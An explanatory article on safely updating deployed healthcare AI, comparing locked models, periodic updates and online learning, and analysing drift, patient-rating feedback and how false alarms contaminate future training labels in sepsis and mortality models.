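# Safe learning after deployment in healthcare AI: feedback loops, compounding errors and patient ratings

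## How healthcare AI changes after it is released

Healthcare AI is software that uses a statistical model fitted to past data to make estimates about patients or converse with them. Two kinds are widely used. Risk-prediction models use a patient's records to calculate a number, such as the chance of a dangerous infection in the next few hours. Conversational systems use large language models, which are programs that generate text, to answer health questions, interview patients before a visit or draft the clinician's notes after it.

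Both families can change once they are in use. Developers can update the software using new records, clinicians' corrections or patient ratings. Whether an update improves the software depends on what the feedback measures and on who checks the change before it reaches patients.

### Training, labels and fine-tuning

A model's *parameters* are numbers that determine which output it gives for each input. A simple risk score may have a few dozen parameters, while a large language model has billions. During training, a program runs the model on past examples, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total error. For a yes-or-no outcome, a common measure of error is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to what happened. This measure penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. For example, a patient given a 90% risk of falling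 ill adds about 0.1 to the total error if she falls ill and 2.3 if she stays well.

An example's *label* is the right answer attached to it. In medicine, somebody usually has to decide what the label is. For example, no single test can establish whether a patient has sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, so researchers compute the label from the records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted a patient as septic when a standard score of organ failure rose by two points or more around the time of a suspected infection. They treated an infection as suspected when clinicians had both ordered a culture of a body fluid and given antibiotics, so the label partly reflects what clinicians did.

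Whether a case is labelled as sepsis depends on the definition used. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three accepted definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters. The definition common in research identified sepsis in 2.9% of encounters, one based on US hospital quality reporting in 1.2%, and the one for public health surveillance in 2.0%. The same model's AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen septic case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without sepsis) ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition.

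*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It starts from the parameters set by earlier training, so it needs far fewer examples than training from scratch. A hospital might fine-tune a purchased sepsis model on its own past admissions, or a company might fine-tune a general language model on medical conversations. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a group in which national regulators try to harmonise their approach. Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) lists fine-tuning as a way to adapt general-purpose models whose original training data do not represent the patients in question.

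Conversation poses a further problem, because a good reply to a worried parent has no single correct wording that could serve as a label. Developers can instead collect people's opinions of replies, as stars, thumbs, or a choice between two candidates. They then train a separate model, the *reward model*, to take a conversation and a possible reply and predict, as a number, how highly people would score that reply. Next, the main model generates many replies, the reward model scores each one, and the training program adjusts the main model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. A few thousand human judgements can therefore steer training on millions of replies that no person reads, and any quirk in those judgements carries over into the training.

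### A sepsis alarm and a cough adviser

Two hypothetical systems illustrate these ideas. One is a hospital model that warns of sepsis. Every 15 minutes it uses each patient's vital signs, laboratory results and medications to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and it alerts the ward team if the score is above a set threshold. The design closely follows real products, such as the sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large US maker of electronic health records, which uses the same 15-minute cycle and scale. Such alerts are meant to get patients treated sooner. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

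The other is a telehealth assistant that advises patients with coughs and colds. A patient describes their symptoms in a text chat, and the assistant suggests resting at home, booking an appointment or going to an emergency department. When the chat ends, the patient can rate it from one to five stars. A similar system has been tested with patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a language-model system named AMIE held text-based urgent-care conversations with patients of a primary care clinic, while a physician watched live over a shared screen and could step in.

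### Four things that people call learning

People say of both systems that they "learn", and the word covers four arrangements with quite different risks.

A *locked model* keeps its parameters fixed while it is in use. If the sepsis model is locked, it gives the same inputs the same score in December as in January. A locked model can still become less accurate through *drift*, a change over time in patients, practice or data. Dutta and colleagues kept their model's version and calibration unchanged for almost six months and detected no drift.

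*Online learning* means updating a deployed model from incoming data as it runs, with no separate release decision for each change. Lee and Lee (2020), in *Applications of continual learning machine learning in clinical practice*, give the familiar example of Netflix and Amazon's recommendation systems, which adjust to what people click. An online sepsis model would compare its scores with each patient's later records and adjust its parameters, so the model used on Tuesday would differ slightly from the one used on Monday.

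With a *periodic update*, the developer trains a new version offline on collected data, tests it, and then decides whether to release it. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes updates ranging from recalibration, which only maps the old scores onto new values, to retraining the whole model. If patients with a score of 40 turn out to have sepsis half as often as they used to, recalibration corrects the stated risk without changing the order of the patients. Retraining the whole model can follow more complicated changes in the data but is also more likely to fit noise. In online learning, new versions go live automatically, so even a model that retrains every night is not learning online if someone must approve each version before its release.

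The last arrangement leaves the parameters unchanged. A language model's reply depends on everything in its input: the developer's standing instructions (the *prompt*), the conversation so far, and any stored notes or documents that the software adds. Changing that input changes the model's behaviour without any training. If the telehealth assistant keeps a note that a patient has asthma, it may send her to a doctor for a cough when it would advise another patient to rest. Deleting the note restores the earlier behaviour, whereas a round of training is harder to undo.

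The IMDRF draft makes a similar distinction in its discussion of what users should know, separating models with no planned updates, models with discrete updates and models that implement their own updates. Memory and prompts don't fit neatly into these categories, which are based on how the model itself changes. A product built on another company's language model, such as the telehealth assistant, may also behave differently when the supplier replaces that model, even if the product's maker changes nothing. IMDRF lists this among the risks that manufacturers should manage.

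### Who supplies feedback, and how late it comes

Patients are the quickest source of feedback. A star rating arrives within seconds of the last message and costs almost nothing to collect. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports that patients of WellSpan, a US health system, gave an AI care agent satisfaction scores between 8.65 and just above 9 on ten-point scales. Such scores don't measure clinical quality. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), patients' satisfaction was not significantly associated with the scores clinicians gave the same conversations.

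Clinicians respond more slowly and less often. They may correct an output while they are looking at it, or grade a batch of cases weeks later. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings from the Montreal Heart Institute, where doctors can rate the output of heart-imaging models as they review it. Over 13 weeks they left 638 ratings, which covered 14.9% of the reports, and 78.1% were positive. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 concerned a missed finding that mattered clinically and 33 a disagreement over a measurement. Another 14 concerned slowness, which retraining on corrected labels would not fix. Kadoury and colleagues warn against reading the approval rate as accuracy, because clinicians look more often at flagged and disputed cases than at cases where everyone agrees. They consider a redrawn outline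 on a scan more informative than a click on "disagree", and such outlines can serve directly as training data.

Deliberate grading gives cleaner labels than either of these, but Lee and Lee call it the rate-limiting step for diagnostic images, because a person has to grade every new image before the model can learn from it.

Recorded outcomes arrive last. Checking a forecast of death within three months takes three months. Feng and colleagues mention second cancers, which may take far longer to appear, and suggest tracking an earlier event, such as survival to day five when the target is survival to day thirty. Sepsis can be checked sooner, but the research definition lets organ failure appear up to 24 hours after the suspected infection, so a program has to wait until that window closes before it can record a "no".

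The gap is wider for the telehealth assistant. Suppose a patient with a cough gets friendly advice to rest, gives five stars, and enters hospital with pneumonia six days later. The developer receives the rating within a minute, but learns about the pneumonia only if somebody has connected the hospital's records to the chat, and often nobody has.

### How developers update these systems in practice

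In 2022, Feng and colleagues found that real-world updates to clinical prediction models were mostly improvised and done only once. The updates that developers described in 2025 and 2026 are better organised but still mainly periodic.

Hospitals can be slow to switch to a better model after its release, as with Epic's sepsis model. Epic released version 1 in 2018 and version 2, which each hospital can fine-tune on local records, in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested both versions in four US health systems, each of which had fine-tuned version 2 on its own past patients before turning it on. Version 2 had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, and did better at every site. By Epic's count, 95 healthcare organisations were using version 2 as of August 2025, while more than 100 were still using version 1.

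Consumer products change faster. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and its free users received new models in March and May 2026. More than 260 physicians have reviewed over 700,000 example responses for the company. Their comments become rubrics, lists of criteria that researchers use to score each new version. OpenAI's account does not mention star ratings from users.

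The fullest published record of a deployed system changing in response to its users concerns Hyperscribe, made by the US company Canvas Medical. Hyperscribe works inside the electronic health record, where it records and transcribes a visit, extracts a list of items to enter, and turns them into structured entries in the patient's chart. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) follows 107 comments that clinicians typed during or after real visits between September and December 2025.

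The largest group, 42 comments, was about missing or overly brief chart entries, especially treatment plans cut down to a sentence. Eight were about words attributed to the wrong person. In one, a patient had talked about her father's psychiatric problems and the note recorded them as hers. Because Hyperscribe logs every intermediate step, the engineers could trace the fault to the prompt for reading the transcript, which was vague about who was speaking. They rewrote it to distinguish patient, clinician and family, and moved to a speech-to-text provider that was better at telling voices apart. They received only two more such complaints afterwards.

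Other comments conflicted. Some clinicians found the notes too close to a transcript, while others found them too compressed. No single setting would have satisfied both, so Canvas Medical let users write prompts describing the style they wanted, which is a simple form of adaptation through context. The engineers also redesigned the buttons for clinicians who could not stop a paused recording. Shah and colleagues report no case of anyone training a model on the comments. A person looked into the problems first, and sometimes the right response was to change nothing. The outcomes the team logged included six engineering fixes and seven explanations to a customer that the software was working as designed.

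Before release, each candidate version had to be tested on a benchmark of 823 cases, most of them from real visits. The version wrote ten notes per case, and a language model scored the notes against rubrics, including 1,646 that twenty clinicians wrote. The first four versions, which differed mainly in prompts and internal structure, all had median scores of 83% or 84%. The median rose to about 95% with the fifth version, when the team switched to newer language models from its suppliers. Most of the gain on this measure therefore came from the suppliers' models rather than from feedback.

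Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while positive remarks rose from 14% to 45%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the 107 comments were spread over several months, with few in any one month, they came from early adopters, and Canvas Medical both makes the product and funded the study. The benchmark scored only finished notes, so it could not have revealed the problem with the pause button, which was discovered only because clinicians complained. Running the benchmark cost about $3,600 for each new version, in addition to 919 hours of clinicians' time, spent mostly on writing and checking the rubrics.

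## Why continuous self-updating is riskier than periodic updating

Testing every new version requires money and clinicians' time, as it did for Hyperscribe, and patients stay with the old version while the tests run. Online learning avoids both the testing and the delay. In their 2022 review, Feng and colleagues note that continual updating can respond quickly to a changed environment, so fewer patients encounter a model that performs badly. Whether online learning is the better choice depends on how quickly the performance of locked models declines, and on what happens when nobody checks the replacement.

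### How locked models decay

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built a model that estimates every 24 hours whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. They used the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained the model on data from 2010 to 2018, then ran it on data from 2019 and 2020 as if it were live.

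Separate experiments on the same records showed that small changes in clinical practice could greatly reduce a model's performance. When one hospital changed how often it ordered BNP, a blood test for heart failure, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. A change in the use of D-dimer, a clotting test, lowered AUROC by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases. But when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, the researchers found no shift. It would have been hard to predict which of these changes would matter, or for which patients.

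Because deaths take weeks to show up in the data, the team looked for drift without using outcomes. A statistical test compared model outputs for the latest 14 days of patients with outputs for earlier ones, and a large enough difference triggered retraining. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or keeping the model locked through the COVID-19 pandemic, though the direction of the result is more credible than its size. Subasri and colleagues give an AUROC gain of 0.44, which would mean that the locked model had fallen to 0.56 or below, close to chance. Elsewhere they report values between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main diagnostic groups.

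A model can also keep ranking patients correctly while its risk estimates become inaccurate. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes this in models predicting whether hospital patients with COVID-19 would survive 28 days. The researchers measured the average gap between predicted and observed survival in a sliding window of 2,000 patients, and updated the model whenever the gap exceeded 3 percentage points. Updating cut the gap by about 10 points. Changing only the intercept, a single number that raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk, worked almost as well as a fuller recalibration.

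Drift sometimes comes from the equipment that supplies a model's data. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator. One example is a breast-screening AI whose recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, tripled after a software update to the mammography equipment altered the images, although the AI itself had not changed. Another is the light boxes used in eye tests, whose bulbs dim with age and distort the measurements. The right repair there is a new bulb, not retraining. A continuously updating model would adapt to the dim light without anyone noticing, and would then be wrong again once someone replaced the bulb.

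Not every model decays, as Dutta and colleagues' stable sepsis model shows, and slow updating was enough for those that did. Subasri and colleagues in Toronto got their best results by updating every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data, and longer training made the model overfit and lose what it had learned before. They call their method continual learning, but 120 days leaves plenty of time for a person to test each version. Their study is good evidence that models need updates, but it does not show that the updates need to be released automatically.

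### The argument against online learning

The argument has four premises:

1. What a deployed system records about its interactions is not verified truth.
2. Under online learning, a change reaches patients before anyone has tested it.
3. The harm from a bad change shows late.
4. By the time anyone has examined a version, a different one is in use.

Together, these premises imply that some updates will be bad, that those updates will affect patients, and that the people responsible will be slow to notice and will struggle to find the cause. But none of the premises is true of every system, and some are also arguments against periodic updates.

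**Unverified data.** Hospital records contain judgements made by busy people, some of whom had already seen the model's output. Feng and colleagues describe a one-time update to a model that predicts delirium in intensive care. To get good labels, the researchers had to keep the people assessing patients from seeing the model's predictions. Online learning uses records as they arrive. A periodic update gives someone the chance to clean the data first, but it is no safer in this respect if nobody does.

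The premise is weak for outcomes that involve little judgement, such as death in hospital, and for those that an instrument measures directly. It is strongest for the telehealth assistant's star ratings.

Continuous updating almost by definition puts untested changes into use, so the risk depends on how often those changes do harm. In the Toronto study, a model's performance at academic hospitals got steadily worse as researchers fine-tuned it on more data from community hospitals. A continuously updated model serving both kinds of hospital could drift in the same way if most of its new data came from one kind, and an average across all patients might hide the loss.

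Developers can use a statistical test to automatically accept or reject each model change that a program proposes, before it goes live. Feng and colleagues say that such testing gives the strongest guarantees of the available methods for approving repeated updates. But the test can catch problems only in the measures it checks, and the guarantees assume that new patients are a random sample from one stable target population. That assumption has probably failed at a hospital that needs frequent updates.

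How long harm takes to appear depends on the outcome. If a model warns that blood pressure will fall within 15 minutes, a monitor can show by then whether it was right, provided nobody treats the patient first. If the telehealth assistant misses a pneumonia, its operators may never find out. A bad periodic update would stay hidden just as long, but it would remain the same update throughout, while a continuously updating model would keep changing.

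Chakraborty (2026) argues in *Beyond P-Values* that validating a system once, before deployment, cannot work if the system keeps learning, because its later behaviour may differ from what the validation measured. The reasoning is sound, but the paper's simulation does not add much to it. In the simulation, AUROC stays near 0.83 for a year while calibration error grows from 0.02 to 0.12, but this happens because the outcome's frequency changes, which would affect a locked model in the same way.

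*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024), written by a team that ran such a system in a toothbrushing app, states that researchers can validate an online algorithm only after the trial has ended. The team advises saving every update, the data that went into it and the version of the code. With such a log, an investigator who receives a complaint in May can reconstruct the model that a patient used on 3 March, but cannot tell whether today's model is safe. This matters much less if each version can differ only slightly from the last, because evidence about yesterday's model then largely applies to today's.

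### How long a bad update stays hidden

Suppose the telehealth assistant holds 10,000 conversations a day, and a bad update causes it to harm 1 patient in 1,000, perhaps by telling people with early pneumonia to rest at home. That makes ten patients a day. Clinicians review 100 conversations a day, chosen at random. The chance that a day's sample includes at least one harmful conversation is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

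or about 9.5%. On average, then, the clinicians wait about ten days before they see a harmful case, and by that time the update has harmed some 100 patients. They could be much less lucky. There is a 5% chance that 30 days go by without a harmful conversation in the sample, and by then the total is 300.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that a clinician can recognise the harm from the transcript, when the pneumonia may become obvious only a week later. It also assumes that one case is enough to raise the alarm. If the previous version already harmed 1 patient in 5,000, ten days of review would have an 18% chance of finding at least one harmful conversation even without a bad update. Reviewing 1,000 conversations a day would cut the average delay to about a day and a half and the number of patients harmed to about 16, but it would take ten times the work.

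Suppose the model now changes every night. If a fault persists from one version to the next, it takes as long to find as before, but clinicians who find a harmful case on day ten must search ten or more updates for its origin. If the fault comes and goes, they may never learn of it. For example, if one nightly version in ten is bad and the next update happens to remove the fault, the bad versions harm about 365 patients over a year. Reviewers come across a harmful conversation on three or four days, and by the time they have discussed it, the version responsible has been replaced.

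Continuous updating also makes clean reviews less informative. If a model stays fixed for 30 days and clinicians find nothing wrong in 3,000 conversations, they can be fairly confident that it harms fewer than 1 patient in 1,000, because at that rate they would see no harm in 3,000 conversations only 5% of the time. A version that lasts one day gets 100 reviews. If all of them are clean, the same reasoning rules out only harm rates above about 3%, which would be 300 patients a day. Pooling reviews from several days gives a better figure only if the versions behave alike, which nobody has checked.

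With a periodic update, the clinicians could do the same 3,000 reviews on test conversations before release. They would have a 95% chance of seeing the fault before it reached any patient, provided the test conversations resembled real ones.

### Online recalibration with guarantees

Defenders of online learning have a good reply, which is that the whole model need not change. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, leave the original model alone and put a small adjustable correction on top of it. If *f* is the original model's score for a patient, the corrected risk is

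*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ₀ − θ₁*f*)).

The parameter θ₀ moves all risks up or down, and θ₁ spreads them out or pulls them together. The developer chooses starting values from an initial set of patients and decides how much confidence to place in them. Each new outcome then shifts the two values slightly through Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence), and the shifts are smaller when the initial confidence is higher.

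Feng and colleagues then measure two kinds of failure, using the average −ln(*p*) error. *Type I regret* is how much worse the updated model performs than the original would have if locked. A safe method keeps it below a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss the developer will tolerate. *Type II regret* is how much worse the updated model performs than it would have with the best corrections chosen in hindsight. Locking the model reduces Type I regret to zero but does nothing to reduce Type II regret. Faster or larger updates generally raise Type I regret and lower Type II regret.

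What makes the method attractive is a proof that Type I regret has a ceiling. For the simplest version the ceiling scales with

(*d*/*T*) × ln(1 + *T*/*d*),

where *d* is the number of adjustable parameters and *T* the number of patients so far. With two parameters the expression equals 0.022 after 500 patients and 0.0017 after 10,000. With twelve parameters it is still 0.09 after 500. If *d* is in the billions, as it would be for a language model, the expression stays close to 1 for any realistic number of patients. For comparison, a model that gives everybody a 50% risk has an average error of 0.69. The formula omits constants, so these values show how the ceiling scales and not its exact height, and the proof covers only corrections of this logistic form. But they make it clear why a guarantee that is useful for two parameters would be empty for a very large model.

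The proof makes no assumption about how patients or their illnesses change, and it would hold even if an adversary picked the data. But it requires the recorded outcomes to be correct. If clinicians record the wrong diagnoses, the guarantee applies to how well the model predicts those wrong diagnoses.

The team tested the method on 108,002 past admissions to University of California, San Francisco hospitals, using it to predict a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Diagnoses became rarer between 2012 and 2020, and the locked model's calibration worsened. Its average calibration error was 1.53 on an index where zero is perfect. Online recalibration reduced this to 0.69, and a variant that expects the best correction to change over time reduced it to 0.45. AUROC stayed close to 0.904, which is expected because the method mostly rescales risks. The researchers had to blend in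 a second model, retrained about every 270 patients, to raise AUROC to 0.925.

The paper reports two limits to this guarantee. It covers only the average over the whole period, so the updated model can be worse than the original for a while. In one simulation, the retrained model deteriorated suddenly, and all the online methods tested got worse before recovering. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each group of patients separately. In another simulation, the variant that had done best on the lung-disease data left a calibration error of 0.59 in a group that made up 20% of patients, against 0.18 in the rest. A developer can run a separate correction for each group, but each correction has fewer patients to learn from, so the upper bound on its error falls more slowly.

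### Online learning in digital health trials

Online learning has also been used with real participants, in trials of health apps that choose when to send a message. These apps use *reinforcement learning*, in which the software tries an action, measures what follows, and makes actions that worked more likely. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Dempsey, 2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure who need to eat less salt. Its algorithm learns when a reminder is likely to get someone to open the app within 30 minutes.

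The toothbrushing trial, Oralytics, is better documented. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles each took part for 70 days. Twice a day, an algorithm determined whether to send each patient a prompt about brushing. It used a linear model with four inputs: the time of day (morning or evening), how well the patient had brushed in the past week, how many prompts they had recently received, and whether they had opened the app the day before. A sensor in the toothbrush measured the result. Every Sunday the algorithm updated one shared model with all the patients' data, and no one had to approve the new version.

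The designers set firm limits on what the algorithm could do:

- It calculated a probability of sending each prompt and then drew at random. The probability could never reach 0 or 1, so no policy it learned could silence the prompts completely or send one every time.
- Staff checked a dashboard daily for participants who were getting too many or too few prompts.
- If data arrived damaged or late, the software stored them but did not learn from them.
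- Each morning it sent every phone a schedule for the rest of the 70 days, which the phone could follow if the connection failed.

The trial needed some of these safeguards. The learning service went down twice, for two days each time. There were 23 people relying on it during the first outage and 24 during the second, and their phones kept using the saved schedules.

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem in a second trial, MiWaves. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm's list still included them, so one participant received the option meant for another. Engineers fixed the mismatch within a day. The checks for an unreasonable number of prompts found no such case in either trial. This is reassuring, but it also means that the trials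 hardly tested the safeguards against bad learning, as opposed to broken software.

To check whether the Oralytics algorithm had learned real effects, the researchers reran the trial 500 times in a simulation where prompts had no effect in a given situation, and compared the results with what had actually happened. The algorithm had correctly learned that an evening prompt helps someone who has been brushing badly, has had few prompts and has not opened the app, and that a morning prompt does not help someone who already brushes well. In another situation, it seemed to have learned that morning prompts help poor brushers, but the simulations produced equally strong patterns by chance. The researchers could tell real learning from noise only after the trial was over, when the algorithm had already acted on both.

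Online learning is acceptable for a toothbrushing app because a mistake usually means only an unwanted or missing notification, the model is small enough for a person to inspect, and the toothbrush reports within a day what the participant did. Such low stakes, few parameters, and quick, reliable outcomes are hard to find together. A two-parameter correction to the sepsis model would have few parameters but would not meet the other conditions. Its labels depend partly on what clinicians ordered, and a patient could die if it sets a risk too low. A hospital could still calculate the correction every night and have someone approve it in the morning, which would make it a periodic update and delay it by only a few hours. The telehealth assistant meets none of these conditions, since it has billions of parameters, could miss a pneumonia, and gets only a star rating as a quick signal.

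## How a model's errors enter its next training data

The sepsis model's labels depend partly on what clinicians order, and an alarm changes what they order, so a false alarm can produce a wrong label. *Label contamination* means that training labels are wrong because clinicians or records followed the model's mistaken output. A new model trained on such labels will tend to repeat the mistakes, which produce more wrong labels.

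### From a false alarm to a wrong label

Suppose a patient becomes dehydrated after surgery and her kidneys start to fail. She has no infection, but her score crosses the threshold and sets off the sepsis alarm. Her doctor knows that treating sepsis late is dangerous, so he orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics.

Months later, the hospital computes training labels from its records. The program labels her as septic because the culture and antibiotics together count as a suspected infection, and her failing kidneys caused the required rise in her organ failure score. She gets this label even if the culture grew no bacteria, because the definition depends on whether a culture was ordered, not on its result. Without the alarm, she would probably not have received antibiotics, and her label would have been "no sepsis".

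The next version of the model trains on her record and others like it, and becomes more likely to raise the alarm for dehydrated surgical patients. Some of their doctors will also order cultures and antibiotics. Everyone involved has acted reasonably, and each label looks normal when checked against the chart.

A locked model contaminates records in the same way but doesn't get worse, because it doesn't learn from them. The damage comes when someone trains a new version or a different model on those records.

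Clinicians sometimes let a system's bad advice into the record. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a language model gave advice inside the record system. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these (58%) appeared in the final documentation. The tool also fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes in 118 encounters, so the clinics were not necessarily worse off for having it. A harmful recommendation is not quite the same as a false alarm, and the study did not involve training a model on the records, but it suggests that clinicians can pass on a large share of a system's errors.

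### A simple model of the loop

A short calculation shows why that share matters. Let *f*(*t*) be the model's false-positive rate after *t* rounds of retraining, meaning the share of patients without the condition who get an alarm. Let *f*₀ be the error that each round of training adds by itself, and *a* the share of false alarms that become labels. Then

*f*(*t*+1) = *f*₀ + *a* × *f*(*t*).

If *a* is below 1, the rate settles at *f*₀ / (1 − *a*). With *f*₀ = 5% and a first model that also starts at 5%, the rate develops as follows:

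| Share of false alarms that become labels (*a*) | After 1 retraining | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 8.8% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 9.0% | 12.2% | 18.4% | 22.9% | 25% |
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 30% | 55% | never |

When *a* = 1, the rate rises by five points each round, and after 19 rounds the model is useless because it raises an alarm for everyone. If *a* were 0.58, the Kenyan share, the rate would settle at about 12%. Small differences in *a* matter most when *a* is close to 1. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the final rate from 25% to 50%.

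The calculation makes some strong assumptions:

- Each new model trains only on records from its predecessor's time in use, and turns every contaminated label into a false alarm.
- New errors never fall on the same patients as inherited ones, so the two simply add up.
- Clinicians accept the same share of false alarms however many there are.
- Only false alarms change labels, and nobody corrects the labels afterwards.

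Most of these make the loop look worse than it would be in a hospital that keeps its old data and whose doctors learn to distrust an alarm that is often wrong. The recurrence is useful for showing how the parts of the loop interact, but not for forecasting a particular model's error rate.

It also tracks the true false-positive rate, which the hospital cannot calculate from its own records. Suppose *a* is 0.8 and the true rate has reached 25%. Out of 1,000 patients without sepsis, 250 get a false alarm, and 200 of those are recorded as septic. The records then show 800 patients without sepsis, 50 of whom had an alarm, so the hospital calculates a rate of 6.25%. If *a* were 1, the hospital would always calculate a rate of zero, no matter how many false alarms the model raised.

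### Simulations on intensive-care records

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated the feedback loop on records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. The models predicted death, which occurred in about 10% of stays. In the scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, clinicians switch her from treatment to palliative care, and she dies as a result. Her record then appears to confirm the prediction.

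To imitate this, the researchers ran the current model on each new batch of patients. In the basic version, they changed the label to "died" every time the model predicted death for someone who had survived, which corresponds to *a* = 1. Then they updated the model on the altered batch and repeated the process. They left the labels of a separate test set unchanged, so they could always measure the true error rate.

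A logistic regression model that started with a false-positive rate of 20% got steadily worse with each update, while its AUROC barely changed. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if retraining raised every patient's score by 30 points, even though many more patients would then cross a fixed threshold. The researchers chose a new threshold after every update to bring the false-positive rate back to 20%, but this didn't work because the calculation included the altered labels and so counted many false alarms as correct. Leaving the threshold fixed made the feedback loop even stronger.

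Adam and colleagues conclude that the false-positive rate is a more reliable sign of the loop than AUROC. That is right for their simulation, where the true outcomes were available, but a hospital would first need some labels that the model had not influenced. They also suggest a test that uses ordinary records to check whether the share of recorded deaths that the model had flagged rises after deployment. With 1,000 training patients and a starting false-positive rate of 20%, the test detected the loop after 20 new patients, before the rate had risen. With only 100 training patients, it took 30 new patients, and by then the rate was 46%. A change in the mix of patients could also raise the share of flagged deaths, so a positive test is a reason to investigate but does not prove there is a loop.

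The update method made a large difference. The worst method, which was the closest to online learning, adjusted the parameters once using only the latest batch. Refitting the model on all data, including the original training set, was among the best, though the false-positive rate still rose. The old records contain correct labels from before the model was in use, which limit how far the wrong labels can shift the parameters.

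Refitting on the past year alone was one of the worst methods, although earlier research on the same hospital's data had recommended it for keeping up with a change of record system. The Toronto team also got its best results by training on a short recent window, but its experiment did not simulate a feedback loop. Recent data help a model follow drift, but they are also the most exposed to contamination by the model. Adam and colleagues found that updating a random forest (which averages many decision trees) gave better results than locking it when there was no loop, but worse results when there was one.

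When simulated clinicians followed the model only some of the time, its false-positive rate rose more slowly. The researchers also simulated clinicians who trusted the model less as its error rate rose, which slowed the feedback loop for one type of model but not for random forests. These simulated clinicians had an advantage that real ones would not have, because their trust depended on an error rate measured on clean data.

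The simulation is a worst case, as its authors say. With 10% mortality and a false-positive rate of 20%, the first batch would gain 18 false deaths for every 10 real ones, and any hospital would notice its recorded mortality nearly tripling. Extra sepsis diagnoses would be easier to miss, because they don't involve recording living patients as dead.

### What makes the loop stronger or weaker

In their second study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues examined what developers can control. They used the intensive-care data again and added two non-medical datasets, one on income and one on credit risk. Their models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks with four hidden layers, which can fit much more complicated patterns.

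Developers often choose the alarm threshold that gives the best F1 score, a measure that combines the share of real cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On the intensive-care data, this threshold gave a false-positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a 9% rate had a slightly lower F1 score at first, but it produced fewer false alarms to contaminate the training data, and from about 2002 onwards the models that used it had better AUROC on average.

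At a starting false-positive rate of 20%, the four-layer network deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, although without the loop it was the better model once it had enough data. The network is more flexible, which helps it learn real patterns but also wrong labels. At a starting rate of 10%, there was no clear difference between the two models. Standard techniques that stop a network from fitting every detail of its training data slowed the loop considerably.

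The results show that frequent small updates did no more damage than rare large ones when the developer kept all the old data, but were clearly worse when the developer trained on a sliding window and threw older data away. This complicates the case against online learning, because a yearly update trained only on last year's records may be more exposed to label contamination than a nightly update that keeps a large set of labels from before the model was introduced.

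Another experiment compared two ways of halving the number of wrong labels. One model started with a false-positive rate of 20%, but only half of its false alarms changed a label. The other started with a rate of 10%, and all of its false alarms changed a label. The first model deteriorated less, although both began with about the same number of wrong labels. Raising the threshold to lower the false-positive rate removes only borderline false alarms, whereas people who catch half of the errors at random also catch some of the confident ones.

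### Cleaning the labels

Across both studies, the most effective remedy was to discard, before each update, every new patient the model had flagged. In the 2020 study, this worked almost as well as removing only the wrong labels, which is possible only in a simulation. However, the only new positive examples left for the model to learn from are the cases it missed. The result may also be specific to these records, because discarding flagged patients improved AUROC even when there was no feedback loop.

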